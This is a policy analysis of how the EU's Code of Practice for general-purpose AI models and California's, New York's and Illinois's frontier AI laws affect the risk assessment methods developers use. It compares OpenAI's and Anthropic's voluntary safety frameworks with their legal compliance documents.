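The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks specific to those models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) offers one way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sees strong incentives to sign and thinks the code may shape expectations elsewhere. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety and security part assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of that part.

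Signatories must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, they write scenarios of how the harm could happen and then analyse the risk, mostly with methods they choose themselves.

| Step | What the code names | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Information not tied to a particular model | Literature reviews, incident data, market analyses, forecasts of general trends, expert interviews or panels, public surveys | Which to use, and how thoroughly |
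| Model evaluations | Question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, uplift trials, simulations | Which to use, though some open-ended testing is compulsory |
| Risk modelling | No particular method, but the work must build on the scenarios | Almost everything |
| Risk estimation | Scores, matrices and probability distributions | Whether to use numbers |

The code requires signatories to do "risk modelling", which is much the same as threat modelling. They must also write scenarios, though the code doesn't mention scenario workshops. Finally, they must estimate when they will have a model that reaches the next tier of risk, and they may use surveys and pooled forecasts to do it.

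Evaluation methods have to be "appropriate for the model and the systemic risk", which makes matching the method to the problem a formal commitment. A company that used the same quiz to assess biological risks and loss of control would struggle to defend that choice.

The code is more specific about how well companies must test. Evaluations must be valid and reproducible, and testers must draw out at least as much of the model's ability as the relevant attackers could. The code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations, which is at the long end of what developers typically allow before a release. That is enough for red-teaming but not for a trial like Active Site's. Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than an accepted earlier one or the company can't find anyone qualified. These rules directly affect time and staffing, two of the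 constraints that push developers towards convenient methods.

A company can skip some of the assessment work if a new model scores no higher than an accepted earlier one on suitable benchmarks and nothing else suggests a greater risk. This resembles the relative assessments that the Frontier Model Forum describes, and is similarly little help with a company's strongest model.

A signatory must estimate the probability of harm and take it into account, but it doesn't have to say what probability would be too high. It may describe a harm as "unlikely" and its impact as "high", so two companies that privately put the chance at 0.1% and 1% could file the same answer. For the four named risks, a signatory must also define its tiers by what models can do, but it doesn't have to add risk estimates to them.

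### A standard without a list of methods

The code calls for "state of the art" evaluation, modelling and estimation. Its glossary defines the term only abstractly, as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology" beyond best practice, though Jackson and colleagues object that the code doesn't define it at all. Best practice is whatever the developers of these models accept as best, so the baseline depends on the companies that the code is meant to hold to account. If none of them asked experts for probabilities, doing so wouldn't count as best practice, though a regulator could still argue that research had made it state of the art.

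Leaving compulsory tests out of the code made sense. In 2025, the year the code appeared, several developers' biological tests could no longer rule out danger, and a fixed list might have kept such tests in use. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also contained no key performance indicators.

The code also deals with outdated tests through its reporting rules. Signatories send a report on each model to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them, and must revise it if their case that the risk is acceptable has been seriously undermined. This could happen because a development has made the old evaluations a poor guide to the real world, or because a much better evaluation method has appeared. A company that kept citing a saturated benchmark in either case would be breaking a commitment.

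Signatories must also be able to justify their choice of method to the AI Office on request. These justifications would come close to the record of reasons that the foresight databases lacked. Companies will give the reasons that look best to a regulator, and the public won't see them. But the AI Office could compare those reasons with what each company did shortly before a launch.

The AI Office needs people who know the field, because an understaffed office would find it hard to tell a developer that its methods had fallen behind. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting warned that nobody at the office was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI, and they supported expanding its safety unit to 100 staff.

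### Three state laws built on the developers' frameworks

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a framework covering ten topics, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. New York and Illinois adopted much the same approach.

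| Law | Main duties | How far it dictates method |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published framework; summaries of risk assessments; incident reports within 15 days | Assumes capability thresholds, but names no test |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same ten topics "in detail"; incident reports within 72 hours | The same, but a new state office can make rules |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Similar framework and summaries; yearly independent audits from 2028 | The same; auditors check compliance |

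The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies California's list almost word for word. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives rulemaking authority to an office in the Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). New York could therefore become more specific about methods later.

The Illinois audits are the largest departure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. Another law firm's summary, Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), describes a shift from documenting procedures to showing that they work as intended. But according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditors will check compliance with the law's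 framework requirements. They could confirm that a company ran every benchmark it promised without assessing whether benchmarks were the right method. Audits might lead developers to rely more on benchmarks, because a score and a date are easier to verify than an expert's judgement. Michael Power's account of organisations that manage their own exposure to blame would predict this.

A company can also break the law by not following its own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, although it isn't clear what counts as a violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, so a first fine could cost less than a trial the company had promised to run, not counting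 the harm to its reputation.

Developers can avoid the problem by promising less. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks already used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps. New York requires detail, which discourages this, but a company can describe a procedure at length and still commit to very little.

### What has changed in the documents

It is early to judge whether laws change which risk assessment methods developers choose. The EU duties applied from August 2025, but enforcement began only in August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. New York's law isn't yet in force.

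OpenAI provides the clearest comparison because it keeps its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, separate from the Frontier Governance Framework, which covers its legal duties.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
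| Severe harm | Thousands killed or seriously injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | More than 50 killed, or more than $1 billion lost, in one incident |
| Judging the risk | Capability thresholds | Estimates of probability and severity, except for manipulation |
| Gathering evidence | Automated tests, then deeper work if needed | Automated tests, then red-teaming, consultation and outside evaluations |

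The second framework covers the same four risks as the EU code, and its definition of severe harm closely follows California's. The code also requires the estimates. OpenAI's models are equally dangerous whichever document applies, so the law most likely explains these differences. Legal duties seem to have changed which risks OpenAI covers and how it expresses the result, but they had less effect on its tests, and it gathers evidence in much the same way under both documents.

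This also weakens one of OpenAI's reasons for leaving nuclear weapons and loss of control out of the Preparedness Framework, that these risks were hard to assess. OpenAI found a way to estimate them when regulators required it. The estimates may be rough, but that didn't justify having none. For manipulation, OpenAI still prefers monitoring after release even though the code calls for an estimate there too, so a legal standard evidently doesn't determine the method by itself.

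Anthropic's Risk Reports, due every three to six months, match the new rules less closely. California asks for summaries of the risks from internal use every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, and the EU code generally requires an updated report on the most capable models every six months. But Anthropic had already moved to a six-month cycle in 2024, and Karnofsky gives other reasons for the reports.

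Testing practice may have changed somewhat. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the code's standard for drawing out a model's abilities with what eight developers reported. It reports that testers allowed flexible amounts of computing in cyber evaluations and gave models five attempts in some weapons tests. Such techniques make a low score more reassuring. However, Anthropic had already identified the lack of these techniques as a fault in its own evaluations in 2024, before the code was final.

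New wording in a developer's framework is weaker evidence that its methods have changed. METR (2025) published an example framework that marks which passages come from the code, including those on validity, reproducibility and open-ended testing. A developer could quickly adopt these passages without changing its tests. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, and most scored near zero on looking for previously unknown risks, which is the purpose of open-ended testing. They also found that some commitments had become weaker between versions without clear justification.

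### Anthropic's separate documents

Anthropic calls version 3.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and says that separate documents will cover any legal requirements that exceed or differ from it. The company wants the policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and leaves California's specific definition to a compliance framework.

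California's legal definition covers more dangers than version 3 of Anthropic's main policy, which dropped radiological and nuclear weapons and has no threshold for cyberattacks. The definition includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic therefore has to explain to California how it assesses dangers that its main policy leaves out.

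This suggests that compliance isn't the main motive for the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic adopted two years before SB 53 and still keeps separate from it. Compliance is a much more likely motive for assessing the risks that appear only in the legal documents. How thoroughly Anthropic assesses those risks would show whether the law has extended serious assessment, such as realistic attack simulations, to neglected risks or has mostly produced paperwork, such as a short checklist.

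Legal caution could also explain the separation, because a company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to keep ambitious promises in a different document. But the separation may not offer much protection, because California's SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. The law cannot have prompted the rewrite of the main policy, since Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for months before the law passed.

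### When practice becomes the rule

Developers' practices also influence regulation. Karnofsky argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that governments find it much easier to require what developers already do, because officials care a great deal about whether a safety measure would slow the industry. He originally hoped that voluntary frameworks would be a testbed for regulation.

The state laws support his argument. California's legislature found that major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", and New York's repeated the finding. Both laws require developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the states' approach as the basis for a de facto national standard. Developers also influenced the details of the Illinois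 bill. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications and audit content addressed concerns from Anthropic and others.

The Frontier Model Forum helps turn companies' practices into an industry consensus that laws can refer to. Its report on frameworks describes how its members identify extreme risks, including through forecasting studies, expert surveys, workshops and tabletop exercises. It also suggests that harmonised practices could help companies choose the baseline against which they measure added risk. A member could follow the report and tell California that it had adopted the industry consensus, even though it had helped write that consensus.

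Regulators have good reason to start from existing practice, because they know the methods are feasible and companies already have people who can carry them out. Karnofsky warns that when a requirement seems unreasonable to the people implementing it, they may follow its wording but ignore its purpose. Companies could also improve a lot by adopting their peers' existing practices. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%.

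The gains would be uneven, though. Matching the best would raise the median company's score on governance, such as who makes decisions and who checks them, from 20% to 75%, but its score on analysing and evaluating risk only from 17% to 39%. The scores involve judgement and measure companies' promises rather than their actions, but they suggest that rules based on current practice would improve risk assessment methods least, because even the best companies offer little to copy.

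Early habits could also become permanent, as may have happened with structural analysis in South American foresight. Developers chose capability thresholds when the frameworks were voluntary, and the EU code now requires capability-based tiers for the four named risks. A company that follows the code can't set its limits for those risks purely in terms of probability. Karnofsky now hopes that companies will adopt more safety practices that don't slow them down, and that governments will then require them. This would produce steady progress but favour quick methods. An uplift trial with expert teams, which might take more than a year, would be unlikely to become a legal requirement this way, however well it suited the risk.

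Regulators can go beyond existing practice, as the EU did by requiring estimates of probability and severity when few developers published any. Illinois's audits are a less clear example, because they resemble the yearly compliance review that Anthropic promises in its own policy.

Whether early choices last will depend partly on how easily regulators can revise them. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of which models and companies the law covers. The EU code's drafters proposed a review about every two years. In that time, METR's time horizons would grow about a hundredfold at their current pace. New York's office can make rules without a new statute, so if its staff can recognise a poor choice of method, it may be the first able to correct it.
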